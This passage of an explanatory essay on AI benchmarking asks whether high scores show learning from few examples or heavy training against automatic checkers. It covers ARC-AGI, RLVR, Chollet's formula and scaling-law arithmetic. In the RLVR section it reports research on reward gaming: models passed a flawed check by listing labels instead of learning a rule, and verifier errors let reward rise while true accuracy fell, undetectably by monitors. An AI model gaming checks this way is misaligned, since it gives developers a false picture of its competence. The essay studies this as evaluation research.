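# Testing whether an AI system learns new tasks from few examples or succeeds where training data and automatic checking are plentiful

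## Why a high score has two explanations

Researchers compare AI systems using benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with an agreed way of scoring the answers. A high score has two possible explanations. The system may have learned to solve a new kind of problem from a few examples or attempts, an ability known as sample-efficient generalisation. Or its developers may have trained it on a great many similar problems, with a program to check the answers, until it did well. Both are achievements, but they support different predictions about how the system will handle a problem that nobody prepared it for.

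Two AI systems take a test of a hundred puzzles. Each puzzle shows three pairs of coloured grids, a "before" and an "after", and then a fourth "before" whose "after" the system must draw. One system has practised on a million computer-generated puzzles of this type, with a program marking every answer. The other has never met such a puzzle and works out each rule from the three pairs. Both get 80 right. The systems prepared differently and would probably perform differently on another type of test, but the score only counts correct answers. Looking at the individual answers helps little, since a correct grid is the same however the system arrived at it.

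The million puzzles are realistic. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a series of tests built on puzzles like these, describes a simple loop: ask a model to invent more tasks of the type, have it solve them, check the solutions with a reliable program, train on the reasoning behind them, and start again. In the designers' estimate the loop can scale to millions of tasks, enough to reduce or remove the need to adapt to anything during the test. Secrecy about the actual test items is no defence against this. A developer who knows only a description of the kind of task can now optimise for it, as the blogger shash42 observes in *Does "generalization" generalize?*

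Entrants to the foundation's 2025 competition came fairly close to the two types. ARC Prize (2025) describes CompressARC, a network of 76,000 parameters that starts from random values and trains on nothing but the one puzzle it has to solve. It reached about 4% on ARC-AGI-2, the harder of the two puzzle sets then in use. The winning team, NVARC, relied heavily on synthetic puzzles and reached 24%. A ranking by score puts NVARC far ahead; a ranking by how much each system got out of three or four examples might well reverse the order. (NVARC also trained on each test puzzle as it met it, so it was a mixture, as most strong systems are.)

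In *Ilya Sutskever*, a November 2025 podcast interview with Dwarkesh Patel, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever compared AI models to human students. One student practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, memorises the techniques and becomes one of the best. Another practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Patel said the second would have the better career. Sutskever agreed, and added that current models resemble the first student, only more so. He offered no measurement to support the analogy, but it shows why the history behind a result matters for predicting the next one.

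### Training against a verifier

A verifiable task is one whose answers can be checked easily and reliably, usually by a program. The program or procedure that checks them is called the verifier. Jason Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* lists five properties of verifiability: people agree on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result closely tracks the quality of the solution, and solutions can be ranked from better to worse. People can also make a task more verifiable. A competition maths problem is hard to check from scratch but trivial to check with an answer key, and a good set of test cases makes a coding problem easier to check in the same way.

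Whether a task has a definite answer is separate from how easily an answer can be checked. Helen Toner, in *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026*, gives the example of a chemical reaction pathway, which either yields the intended substance or does not, but finding out takes laboratory work. A poem that has to satisfy a list of formal constraints has no single right version, yet a reader can quickly check whether it meets them.

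Verifiable tasks matter so much because of a training method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on an openly documented language model. Developers take a language model already trained on a large body of text and give it problems. The model writes several complete attempts at each problem, which differ because its sampling is partly random. The verifier gives each correct attempt a fixed reward and each incorrect one nothing. Training then adjusts the model's weights to make the rewarded attempts more probable, and the cycle repeats with the updated model. Large-scale use of RLVR on mathematics and code has produced "reasoning models", which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering.

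Because no person has to read the attempts, the model can make as many as the available computing power allows. But it can't learn anything from this method unless two conditions are met.

Training with automatic checking requires a reliable check. Suppose the verifier accepts a fraction $p$ of a model's attempts, and a share $q$ of those accepted are wrong. Training maximizes $p$, but the developers want to maximize the rate of correct answers, $p(1-q)$. If training moves $p$ from 0.5 to 0.7 and $q$ from 0.1 to 0.5, the reward rises by 40% while the rate of correct answers falls from 0.45 to 0.35. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, derive the conditions under which this happens and observe it in a language model. They also prove that, without further information about correctness, no monitor can detect the wrong acceptances from the training record, however complete,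 because the record would look the same if every accepted answer were right. They propose auditing some of the accepted answers by other means.

Work by Helff and colleagues bears directly on learning from few examples. A model had to infer a general rule from labelled examples, but the verifier checked only whether the model's response labelled those examples correctly. Models trained this way often skipped the rule and listed the labels one by one, which passed the check without any generalisation.

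Verifiability comes in degrees, because many real checks are reliable only when they reject an answer. An answer that has the wrong format or breaks a stated constraint is certainly bad, but one that satisfies every listed constraint may still be wrong. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) treats tasks with such checks as a separate class.

The other requirement is some initial chance of success. In GRPO, a widely used form of this training, the model makes $G$ attempts at a problem with rewards $R_1,\dots,R_G$, and each attempt counts according to how far it did better or worse than its group:

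$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

*Do Not Step Into the Same River Twice* (2025) explains that if every attempt fails, all the rewards equal their mean, so every $A_i$ is set to zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. With 16 independent attempts and a 20% chance of success on each, all of them fail about 3% of the time. With a chance of one in a thousand, all of them fail about 98% of the time. This situation is not rare. *GHPO* (2025) reports that a model with 7 billion parameters failed 52% of about 900,000 competition problems. A stronger model would fail fewer, but it would still learn nothing from problems so hard that all its attempts fail.

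Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, tried to train a small model on a task it never solved. The task was to find the path from the centre of a star-shaped graph to a given tip, with ten branches of ten nodes each. Plain reinforcement learning failed, and so did three methods intended to give credit for partial progress or make the attempts more varied. The model learned the task when training included an equal number of easier graphs, with five branches of five nodes, which it could sometimes solve. Not all easier graphs helped. Practice on graphs with two branches taught the model to try two branches and stop, and practice on very short branches taught it to look the answer up in the list of connections. This is one small model on one artificial task, but it suggests that RLVR reaches a difficult problem through related problems that exercise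 the same skill and that the model can already sometimes solve. A developer who can supply many such problems can get a high score on a task the model could not initially solve.

### Where the checking happens

A task can be called "verifiable" without specifying who checks the work or when. Checking can happen while developers train the system, while the system works on the test task, or when the examiner grades the result. A task may allow checking at any one of these stages without allowing it at the others.

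In competition mathematics, developers can check many of a model's answers during training because they have answer keys for thousands of past problems. During the test, the model gets no feedback and has to judge for itself whether its reasoning is going wrong. Yegon Kim, in *Rethinking Verifiability*, calls the answer key privileged information because it is available for the training problems but not when the model attempts a new one.

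Kim contrasts this with AlphaEvolve, a Google system that searches for solutions to a single problem by generating candidates, scoring them with a program and building on the best. Wei cites one of its problems, which was to find the smallest hexagon that holds eleven hexagons of unit size. The system doesn't need an answer key or similar problems with known solutions, because the scoring program works on the test problem itself and can be run any number of times.

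Feedback during a test can also be partial. In the grid puzzles, a solver can test a rule on the three given pairs and reject it if it fails on any of them, but a rule that fits all three may still produce the wrong fourth grid. The newer tasks in *ARC-AGI-3* are small games without instructions. The player sees how the screen changes after each move but doesn't find out that it has won until the level ends. The examiner then grades the number of moves against a human baseline, a criterion that the instructions to the model do not mention.

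The examiner's check may be the only one available for a written legal analysis. Experienced lawyers can grade a few dozen analyses, but they are too slow and expensive to grade the millions of attempts used in large-scale RLVR, and they do not check the system's work while it writes.

How to interpret a high score depends on where the checking happens. If answers were checked automatically during training, practice may explain the score. If they were checked during the test, search may explain it. Toner notes that OpenAI's o3 model reached 88% on the first ARC-AGI benchmark by making 1,024 attempts at each problem and choosing among them by a method that OpenAI did not disclose. Automatic grading by the examiner does not imply either kind of checking, but in practice it tends to come with checking in training, because a program that can grade a test can also grade practice problems. Wei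 remarks that virtually every popular benchmark of the past ten years has had the first four of his properties. The tasks that are most convenient for examiners are therefore also among the easiest to train for.

### Coverage and feedback

*ARC-AGI-3*, an April 2026 paper from the designers of the ARC-AGI tests, generalizes these observations. It claims that reasoning models can automate any domain if the base model (the model before its reasoning training) has enough knowledge of the domain and the domain gives exact feedback on whether an answer is correct. ARC Prize had named the same two conditions in December 2025, saying that tasks that met them needed "no new science" and citing that year's results in olympiad mathematics and competitive programming.

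The claim fits well with how RLVR works. Domain knowledge gives the model its initial chance of success, and exact feedback reliably checks its answers. But the designers go further and infer that these models' reasoning is tied to what the models know, whereas human reasoning is not. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the technical report on the competition, describes frontier performance as "fundamentally constrained to knowledge coverage".

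That step is weaker because conditions that are sufficient for automation may not be necessary. A model that did well in a domain without exact feedback would be evidence against the second claim but not the first. "Enough knowledge" also has no independent measure. If the only sign of sufficient coverage is that the model succeeds, any failure can be blamed on insufficient coverage, and no result could count against the claim. The claim is best read as an informed view from people who have tested many systems and who also build benchmarks intended to expose the gap they describe.

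### What depends on the distinction

In an essay written soon after OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini in the spring of 2025, Toner asks where else, beyond mathematics and coding, developers can automatically grade answers to hard problems, and how far gains in the graded areas will carry over to others. If developers can grade answers automatically in nearly every field, they can train systems to score highly across the economy with little need for gains to carry over. If automatic grading stays confined to a few fields, progress everywhere else has to come from generalisation or, as Andrej Karpathy adds in *Verifiability*, from weaker means such as imitation.

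Developers are working on the first question by asking language models to grade answers. Toner notes that a model can assess almost anything, but nothing guarantees that its grades reflect what people care about, so developers have to show that the approach works for each type of problem separately. On the second question, she already saw some spill-over. For instance, the habit of noticing a mistake and going back is useful well outside mathematics. She guessed that automatic grading would extend to some new fields, covering a small part of what people want from AI, and that the resulting generalisation would let developers manage with small, hand-made datasets elsewhere. "Small" might still mean hundreds or thousands of examples per field, far more than three pairs of grids.

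Toner also gives the example of OpenAI's Deep Research, a product that searches the web and writes reports, which earned strong reviews. OpenAI said that it had trained the system by reinforcement learning on new browsing tasks. The company may have found a way to grade such tasks automatically and at scale, or earlier training on mathematics and code may have made the underlying model so quick to learn that a little browsing practice was enough. Toner could not say which explanation was right, and an outsider cannot tell from the quality of the reports.

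Dwarkesh Patel, in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, believes that most recent progress has come from more and better data, and that models still need vastly more of it than people do. But he argues that this may matter less commercially than it seems. Much of what an accountant, an analyst or a programmer does is common work, which developers can include in the training data. A person who had to read every public code repository before becoming a competent programmer would not be worth training, because a human life is too short and one person can work on only one project at a time. A developer pays to train a model once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions. Patel takes the revenue of the AI companies as a sign that this approach is working. Revenue is a sign of value, but the figures do not separate the value that came from practised tasks from the value that came from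 generalisation.

Patel himself limits the argument. He says some jobs, including software engineering, involve problems every day that are far from anything in the training data, and he is willing to bet that demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than when he wrote. A benchmark made of common tasks does not measure how much of a job consists of such tasks. For the less common work, Patel says the companies plan to automate AI research first and then have the automated researchers solve sample efficiency. He leaves open whether systems without human-level sample efficiency can do that research.

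## Choosing what to count as learning from few examples

To test whether a system learns from few examples, an evaluator has to decide what to measure. The ARC tests grew out of François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), which separates skill from skill acquisition. Skill is how well a system performs a task, and skill acquisition is how it learns to perform tasks it did not know in advance. Chollet equates intelligence with the efficiency of skill acquisition.

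Tests of skill are a reasonably good way to measure people's ability to learn. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong player must have learned it and can probably learn other things. A chess program's strength may come entirely from its programmers. Chollet describes how developers can give a system skill without any ability to learn new tasks, either by building in prior knowledge or by adding training data. His extreme case is a lookup table that stores past situations with a good response to each. In a new situation, it uses the response to the most similar stored one. With unlimited data, such a table can master any video game, but its ability to generalise stays tiny. A real example from the time is OpenAI Five, which beat top players of the video game Dota 2 after 45,000 years' worth of play. It could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and within days of its public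 release, players who were not champions found ways to beat it reliably.

The developer's experience matters too. An engineer might study a set of images, write fixed rules for sorting them and run those rules on new images. The program has learned nothing, and its success comes from what the engineer saw. Chollet uses the term "developer-aware generalisation" for the ability to handle situations that neither the system nor its developer has encountered. The usual notion in machine learning, which he calls system-centric, covers any situation new to the system, even if the developer has encountered it. By the developer-aware standard, a good result is weaker evidence of generalisation if the system practised on synthetic puzzles, even if none of them matches a test item.

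He also grades generalisation by how far new cases are from earlier ones. It is local when new cases come from a distribution the system has sampled densely, such as unseen photographs of cats and dogs. It is broad when the system handles a wide category of tasks, including situations its creators could not foresee. It is extreme when new tasks share only abstract features with earlier ones.

### A formula for skill acquisition

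Chollet builds his measure on algorithmic complexity. The complexity of a string, $H(s)$, is the length of the shortest program that outputs it, and $H(s\mid t)$ is the length of the shortest program that outputs $s$ when given $t$ as input. Since a solution to a task is a program, these lengths can express how much of the solution a system already has.

For a given task, let $S$ be the shortest program that reaches the required skill in the test, and let $I_0$ be the system before it trains on the task. The system's priors, $P$, are the share of the solution that it starts with:

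$$P = \frac{H(S) - H(S\mid I_0)}{H(S)}$$

Its experience, $X$, is the relevant information that the training data add, where $I_t$ is the system at step $t$ and $d_t$ the data it receives at that step:

$$X = \frac{1}{H(S)}\sum_t \left[H(S\mid I_t) - H(S\mid I_t, d_t)\right]$$

Only information that is both relevant and new to the system counts. If a fast learner takes in everything useful from the first ten of a hundred steps, only those ten count, whereas all hundred count for a slow learner that needs them.

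Generalisation difficulty, $G$, is the share of the solution still missing from the initial system and the simplest fit to the examples put together. With $R$ as the shortest program that performs perfectly on the training examples,

$$G = \frac{H(S\mid R, I_0)}{H(S)}$$

(Chollet's wording describes the share that these "explain", but his formula gives the share they leave unexplained, and the rest of his argument depends on the unexplained share.) He illustrates the idea with labelled points on a line. The point −0.75 is labelled false and 0.15 is labelled true, and a very short program, "true if above zero", fits both. The next point, −0.1, is labelled true. The short program gets it wrong, while a longer program that stores the points and copies the label of the nearest one gets it right. Difficulty is high when the simplest rule that fits the examples is far from the rule that the test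 requires.

The full measure combines these quantities:

$$\text{Intelligence} = \underset{T}{\mathrm{Avg}}\left[\omega_T\,\theta_T \sum_{c} p_c\,\frac{G}{P + X}\right]$$

Here $\theta_T$ is the required skill on task $T$, $\omega_T$ is the value the evaluator places on reaching it, and $p_c$ is the probability of a training sequence $c$. The sum includes only sequences that bring the system to the required skill, so an unreliable learner scores lower. A system scores highly if it starts with little relevant knowledge, receives little relevant data, and still reliably becomes good at valued tasks that demand much more than the examples show.

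Suppose the shortest solution to a task is 1,000 bits long. One system starts with 200 of those bits and gets 300 from the examples, and the task's difficulty for it is 0.6. Its ratio is 0.6/(0.2 + 0.3), or 1.2. Another starts with 800 bits and gets 100 from the examples, with a difficulty of 0.1, so its ratio is 0.1/(0.8 + 0.1), or about 0.11. Both reach the required skill, so an ordinary test would score them equally. Prior knowledge lowers the ratio in two ways: it adds to the denominator, and it limits the numerator, $G$, to at most about $1-P$.

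Nobody can calculate this for a large language model, because algorithmic complexity is uncomputable, meaning that no program can find the shortest description of every string. Even an approximation would require a reasonably short solution program for each task, and nobody has one for writing a legal analysis. It would also require an estimate of how much of that program the model's billions of weights already contain. Chollet calls it impractical to quantify prior knowledge fully. He gave no figure for the generalisation difficulty of the original ARC puzzles, and listed this among the benchmark's weaknesses. He hoped to estimate the difficulty from how well people did on each puzzle.

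In *Model-agnostic Measure of Generalization Difficulty* (2023), Boopathy, Liu and colleagues approximate a related quantity, the amount of inductive bias a task requires. Inductive bias means a learner's built-in assumptions, such as the architecture of a network. Only a fraction of the hypotheses that fit a task's training data also work on new data, and the smaller that fraction, the more bias the learner needs. They measure the required bias as minus the logarithm of the fraction, so if one fitting hypothesis in 1,024 generalises, the bias has to supply 10 bits. By their approximation, the required bias grows exponentially with the number of dimensions along which the data really vary, and falls much more slowly as the training set grows. They apply the measure to image classification and simple control problems, where these dimensions have a fairly clear meaning, but the dimensions have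 no obvious equivalent in a grid puzzle with three examples.

Test designers try to hold the formula's ingredients roughly constant instead of using the formula itself. Chollet recommends listing the prior knowledge that a test assumes and comparing only systems with similar priors. The tasks should be new to both the systems and their developers. The evaluator then sets a level of skill that every system can reach and measures how much experience each one needs to reach it. Chollet also advises against tasks for which developers can generate new data at will, but the synthetic puzzles of 2025 showed that such tasks are hard to avoid.

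*On a measure of intelligence* (2024) is a commentary written as a dialogue. One speaker doubts that the broad everyday notion of intelligence reduces to efficient skill acquisition, but accepts that efficient acquisition is a sign of intelligence. Chollet does not claim that his definition is the only correct one. A test of learning from few examples can use his distinction without settling what intelligence is.

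### Measures that designers can compute

Language-model developers have long reported scores with $k$ examples placed in the prompt. Learning from material in the prompt, without any change to the model's weights, is called in-context learning. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) report in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* that Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, scored 67.6% on exam questions in 57 subjects with five examples in the prompt, where random guessing gives 25%. They give no zero-example score alongside this result, so the examples may have contributed anywhere from nothing to about forty points.

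On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, Chinchilla scored 43.6% with no examples, 58.5% with five and 66.7% with ten. Gopher, an earlier and larger DeepMind model, went from 29.5% with none to 43.7% with ten. Ten examples therefore raised Chinchilla's score by 23 points and Gopher's by 14, gains that the final scores alone would not show. But the examples may have taught the models what sort of answer the questioner wanted, and little about which beliefs are true.

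Counting the examples needed to reach a fixed score is closer to what Chollet had in mind. He suggested letting a solver request new inputs for the same puzzle, with feedback on each answer, until it was reliably right, and scoring it by the amount of feedback it used. He also suggested adapting game contests by training a system on one game, then counting how much practice it needs to become competent at unannounced variants. But the result depends on where the evaluator sets the threshold. A system that never reaches the threshold gets no result, and one that starts above it gets a perfect result without learning anything.

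The area under the learning curve avoids the choice of a threshold. Je and Raffel (2025), in *Efficiently Estimating Data Efficiency for Language Model Fine-Tuning*, took one open model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and trained it further on each of 30 tasks from fields such as law, medicine and finance, using between 50 and 5,000 examples. For each task $k$ they average the performance $f_k(n)$ over every number of examples $n$ up to $N=5{,}000$:

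$$\mathrm{AUC}_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=0}^{N} f_k(n)$$

A few dozen examples were enough to match or exceed human performance on some tasks, while others took thousands. Accuracy with no examples was a poor predictor of how many examples a task needed.

Several details of Je and Raffel's method affect the result. They rescale accuracy so that the zero-example score becomes 0 and the best attainable score becomes 1. In their experiments, they put the number of examples on a logarithmic scale, which gives more weight to the early part of the curve. When more data lowers the model's score, they keep the earlier, higher score. Keeping the higher score suits a developer deciding how much data to pay for, but it would hide unstable learning in a comparison of systems.

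Another approach is to count how often each fact appears in the training data. In *From Data to Knowledge*, Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025) trained eight small models, covering four designs in two sizes each, on the same five billion tokens of Wikipedia (a token is a word or part of a word). They estimated how often each of a large set of facts occurred in the text and tested whether the models could pick out the right answers. On facts with at least 1,024 occurrences, every model scored between 79% and 89%, and the larger ones had no consistent advantage. On rarer facts, the models scored between 26% and 33%, and the larger model of each design did better, a difference that a test made up of common facts would have missed.

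They then fit a curve in which the chance of recalling a fact with $x$ occurrences is $1 - 0.88/(1+x)^{\alpha}$, with a separate $\alpha$ for each model. By these curves, the larger Llama-type model has an even chance of recalling a fact that occurs about 110 times, while a GPT-2-type model of almost the same size needs about 320 occurrences. These figures are rough because the curves underestimate recall of very common facts. The occurrence counts are also approximate, because a sentence counts if it names both the subject and the object of a fact, whether or not it states the relation between them. The method requires the complete training text, which outsiders seldom have for commercial models, and it measures recall of stated facts, which is a different ability from solving a new kind of problem.

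In interactive tests, designers can count actions, as in the ARC games of 2026, where moves are graded against a human baseline. Counting actions measures exploration, which a fixed set of examples cannot do. But it leaves out the computation between moves, so a system that works through a thousand possibilities before each move can look as efficient as one that considers two. Chollet listed computation, time, energy and risk as other kinds of efficiency an evaluator might want to include. The count also depends on earlier practice, since a player who has practised similar games will need fewer moves from the start.

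### Two systems with the same final score

This invented example shows how much these measures can differ. System A scores 80% on a task with no examples and 82% with 16. System B scores 10% with none, 75% with 4 and 82% with 16. The areas in the table are calculated with straight lines between the measured points.

| Measure | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Score after 16 examples | 82% | 82% |
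| Examples needed to reach 75% | 0 | 4 |
| Average score from 0 to 16 examples (area) | 81% | 69.5% |
| Gain over the zero-example score | 2 points | 72 points |
| Area rescaled from the zero-example score to 100% | 0.05 | 0.66 |

The final scores are equal, and A does better on both the threshold and the plain area. Yet only B has shown any learning. A could already do most of the task before it saw any examples, and that prior ability raises its area at every point on the curve. Rescaling as Je and Raffel do puts B ahead, but the result then depends on the ceiling. If the evaluator sets the ceiling at 82%, the best observed score, A's rescaled area rises to 0.50 and B's to 0.83, because A's two-point gain now counts as complete success.

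Evidence of learning therefore needs a fair zero-example baseline, preferably with the whole learning curve and not just a summary of it. B may have scored 10% without examples because it could not interpret the task, or only because it lacked the answer format, in which case the four examples taught it a format. An evaluator can reduce this doubt by including full instructions and the answer format in the zero-example condition. The comparison also doesn't prove that A learns badly, because A had only 20 points left to gain. Testing how well A learns would require a task where it starts low.

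### Where to start counting

An evaluator can count only the data a model is given in the test, or all the data it has processed since training began. The two counts can be far apart, because a model given no examples in the test has still been trained on trillions of words. The choice makes a large difference for people too. Patel observes that a teenager learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice. Adding every waking hour since birth brings the total to about 90,000 hours.

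For language, Patel uses the long count. He supposes that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour, or about 200 million by adulthood, and he treats words and tokens as equal. Frontier models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, which he calls close to a million times as many. The human figure is generous, because 200 million words at that rate take 100,000 hours, or about 15 hours a day for 18 years. "Close to a million" describes the upper part of his range for models, since 10 trillion tokens is 50,000 times the human figure, 100 trillion is 500,000 times, and a million times would be 200 trillion. Chinchilla, with 1.4 trillion tokens in 2022, had about 7,000 times the human amount.

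The ratio of a model's exposure to a person's does not by itself measure how efficiently each learns. Chollet holds that a fair comparison requires the same scope of tasks and the same level of skill. Frontier models cover more languages and subjects than any one person, but they still lag behind people at some tasks, such as controlling a robot in open-ended work. The gap in exposure is so wide that these differences may not account for all of it, but they make its exact size hard to interpret.

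One objection to counting examples from birth is that evolution had already done the equivalent of pre-training, so the count understates how many examples people need. Patel replies that the human genome holds about 3 gigabytes, of which only 1–2% codes for proteins, while the weights of a frontier model fill terabytes. He argues that evolution cannot have stored a trained network in so little space. He thinks it more likely found good settings for learning, including what the brain should optimise.

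This reply rules out one way evolution could have helped, but it does not show that the help was small. In Boopathy and colleagues' terms, each bit of well-chosen bias can halve the set of hypotheses a learner has to consider, so a few megabytes could save an enormous amount of data. Chollet attributes people's ability to learn quickly to innate assumptions about objects, goals, numbers and space.

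Patel also replies that even after pre-training, models need a great deal of data for each additional skill, whereas an educated person does not need a hundred professors to learn a new programming language. This comparison does not depend on the genome, and it is more useful to a test designer because it starts both learners after their general education. The evidence is mixed. In the fine-tuning experiments, some tasks took thousands of examples and others took a few dozen, but most were classification or question-answering tasks, and none was as large as learning a programming language.

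The other objection is that people take in far more than words. Patel accepts that sight, sound and touch would raise the human total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens. A model trained on 10 to 100 trillion tokens would then get only 100 to 10,000 times as much data as a person. He answers that people who are blind or deaf lack much of this input and have the same general intelligence, so the sensory data cannot be what makes people smart. But blind and deaf people still take in data through their other senses, so his examples show that people can do without a particular sense, not that a mind could develop on 200 million words alone.

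The long count measures what it takes to build a competent system from scratch, and the short count measures how quickly the finished system learns something else. The two counts are the same only for a system like CompressARC, which starts each puzzle with random weights. For a model that is already trained, a test of learning from few examples has to use the short count, with a zero-example baseline and tasks that the training did not cover. Researchers who control the training data can also withhold a skill and measure how many examples the model needs to learn it.

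### How much data a larger model could save

Larger models learn more from the same data, but Patel argues that growth cannclose the gap with humans, because even infinitely many parameters would reduce the data requirement only by a factor of about 10. He puts current frontier models at roughly 5 trillion parameters, while the human brain has about 100 trillion synapses. If a synapse is worth one parameter, models would have to grow 20-fold to match the brain's size.

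The argument relies on a formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted to the results of more than 400 training runs:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

$L$ is the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token of text. $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of training tokens. $E$ is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, since text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the added loss from having too few parameters, and the third is the added loss from having too little data. The fitted exponents are $\alpha \approx 0.34$ and $\beta \approx 0.28$.

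The cost of training is roughly proportional to $N \times D$. A compute-optimal model has the lowest loss for its cost, so a small exchange of data for parameters, with $ND$ held constant, leaves its loss unchanged. Raising $N$ by 1% lowers the parameter term by about $\alpha$%, and cutting $D$ by 1% raises the data term by about $\beta$%. The two effects cancel when

$$\alpha\,\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} = \beta\,\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

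*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) reaches the same condition by setting the derivative of the loss to zero. The parameter term is therefore $\beta/\alpha$ times the data term, and the loss above $E$ is $(1+\beta/\alpha)\,B/D^{\beta}$.

Now let the number of parameters grow without limit, so that the parameter term vanishes. The smaller amount of data $D'$ that gives the same loss satisfies

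$$\frac{B}{D'^{\,\beta}} = \left(1+\frac{\beta}{\alpha}\right)\frac{B}{D^{\beta}} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \frac{D}{D'} = \left(1+\frac{\beta}{\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

With the published exponents, this is $(1 + 0.28/0.34)^{1/0.28}$, or about 8.5, so Patel's factor of about 10 is slightly too high. $A$, $B$, $E$ and the size of the original model cancel out, so the saving is the same at every scale. For the 20-fold increase in parameters that would match the number of synapses in the brain, the saving is about 4.5.

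In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed much of the data from a chart and found that the 2022 formula, with its published exponents, fitted it poorly, partly because the fitting procedure had stopped too early. Their own exponents, 0.348 and 0.366, give a maximum saving of about 7.1. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fits a different collection of web text with both exponents constrained to be equal, and the resulting value of 0.353 also gives about 7.1. Patel says that other constants would not change the nature of the result. He is right for these fits, but the saving is sensitive to $\beta$ and would be about 1,000 if both exponents were 0.1.

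Assuming unlimited parameters also means extrapolating far beyond models that had at most 16 billion and saw most of their training text only once. The formula also assumes that the training method stays the same. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) examines how much more a model can learn from a fixed amount of text when methods improve and computing power is unlimited. The best recipe combines larger models with repeated passes over the text, stronger safeguards against memorising it, and the pooled predictions of several separately trained models. At 200 million tokens, Patel's figure for a human upbringing, it needs 5.17 times less data than the baseline. That figure already includes the benefit of larger models, so multiplying it by 8.5 would count that benefit twice. Both factors are far smaller than 50,000.

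The derivation does not apply to in-context learning. $D$ counts training tokens, and $L$ is an average over text like the training text. No term represents examples in a prompt, and two models with the same loss could gain very different amounts from three worked examples of an unfamiliar puzzle. Patel's argument is good evidence that extra parameters alone will not reduce the text needed for pre-training to human quantities, but it does not limit how few examples a trained model might need for its next task.

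### Breadth of performance as a different target

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, would rather evaluators stopped trying to measure intelligence. Researchers have never agreed on what it is, they argue, and tests of it predict little. In their comparison, models that do better on the ARC tests are not reliably better on LMArena, where people vote for the answer they prefer, or on practical tests such as answering questions and extracting names from text. They propose measuring generality, which they define as a model's expected performance over a distribution $Q$ of tasks:

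$$E_G(M) = \mathbb{E}_{t\sim Q}\left[f_M(t)\right]$$

where $f_M(t)$ is the performance of model $M$ on task $t$, on a scale from 0 to 1.

Under this definition, it doesn't matter how the model came by its performance. That suits a buyer, and Chollet agrees that skill is the right measure when the stated task is the whole purpose. But systems A and B, each given 16 examples, would be rated equal. Chollet had considered broad sets of tasks in 2019 and concluded that they still measure skill if developers know the tasks in advance, because developers can prepare for fifty tasks just as they can for one.

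A thought experiment that Dhar and colleagues offer in support of generality illustrates his point. Several engineers build robots to play handball, badminton and polo. One engineer aims at generality, optimises for all three games and gets a robot that plays them all. Another optimises only for handball and badminton, and that robot fails at polo. Dhar and colleagues use the example to show the danger of a fixed list of tasks, but the difference between the robots is that only the successful one was trained for polo. Neither robot has had to learn a game that its engineer did not foresee.

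Dhar and colleagues also recognise that two models might have the same mean even though one fails on the easiest tasks and the other on the hardest. They therefore plot success against difficulty and use the inverse of the curve's spread as a further measure of generality. On its own, this measure can make a more capable model appear less general. By their formula, a model that solves everything up to difficulty 1 and nothing beyond scores about 3.5, while one that solves everything up to difficulty 2 scores about 1.2, so the measure is informative only for comparing models of similar overall ability.

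Their evidence about prediction is a stronger objection. Chollet conceded from the start that nobody had established whether systems that do well on ARC also do well on other tasks, and he called his hopes for a system that could solve it highly speculative. An ARC score is therefore a weak basis for predicting how useful a model will be. The low agreement between ARC and practical tests is harder to interpret as evidence about learning. It could arise because preparation explains the practical scores while learning explains the ARC scores, or because the ARC puzzles measure nothing of wider importance.

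The two positions are closer than they look. Dhar and colleagues want a diverse and representative sample of tasks chosen at the time of evaluation, not a permanent list of core tasks. If evaluators drew that sample after the developers had finished their work, and included kinds of task the developers could not have anticipated, average performance on it would come close to measuring developer-aware generalisation.

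## Building tasks the system has not been trained on

Outsiders seldom know what a commercial model was trained on, so test designers cannot simply pick tasks that are absent from its training data. Instead, they use tasks the model is unlikely to have been trained on. They write a new version of an old test, wait for new problems to appear, generate problems with a program, change the rules of a familiar task, or use the prompt to teach something invented or very obscure.

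Some of these methods produce new instances of a kind of task the system may already be able to do, while others produce new kinds of task. Multiplying 4,817 by 392 is a new instance for most people, but anyone who learned long multiplication can do it. A new kind of task requires a method the solver has not learned. The boundary isn't sharp. shash42 treats generalisation as a continuous spectrum that depends on how far a task is from the training data and how heavily developers optimised the model for nearby tasks.

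### Fresh versions of a known test

Remaking a test can reveal contamination, the presence of test items or close copies of them in the training data. Writers create new items to the original specification, and the designer checks that people find both versions equally hard. Each model then takes both versions, and a model that does better on the original has probably memorised some of it.

The best-known remake is GSM1k (2024), a new version of the GSM8k set of grade-school maths problems. Sharma and Chopra (2026), in *EsoLang-Bench*, cite the GSM1k finding that models were systematically more accurate on the original, by up to 8% for some models. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap of 8 points, because if a model gets about 80% on two tests of 1,000 items each, sampling error moves the difference by about 3.5 points either way.

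But a small difference in difficulty between the two versions could also produce such a gap. If the new version is 5 points harder for everyone, a model that memorised nothing will still drop by 5 points. Testing people who have seen neither version, or a model that predates the original test, can reveal the difference because they could not have memorised the answers.

Equal scores on the two versions are evidence that a model has not memorised the items, but they don't rule out training on many problems of the same kind. A model trained on a hundred thousand similar word problems would do well on both versions.

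### Problems dated after training

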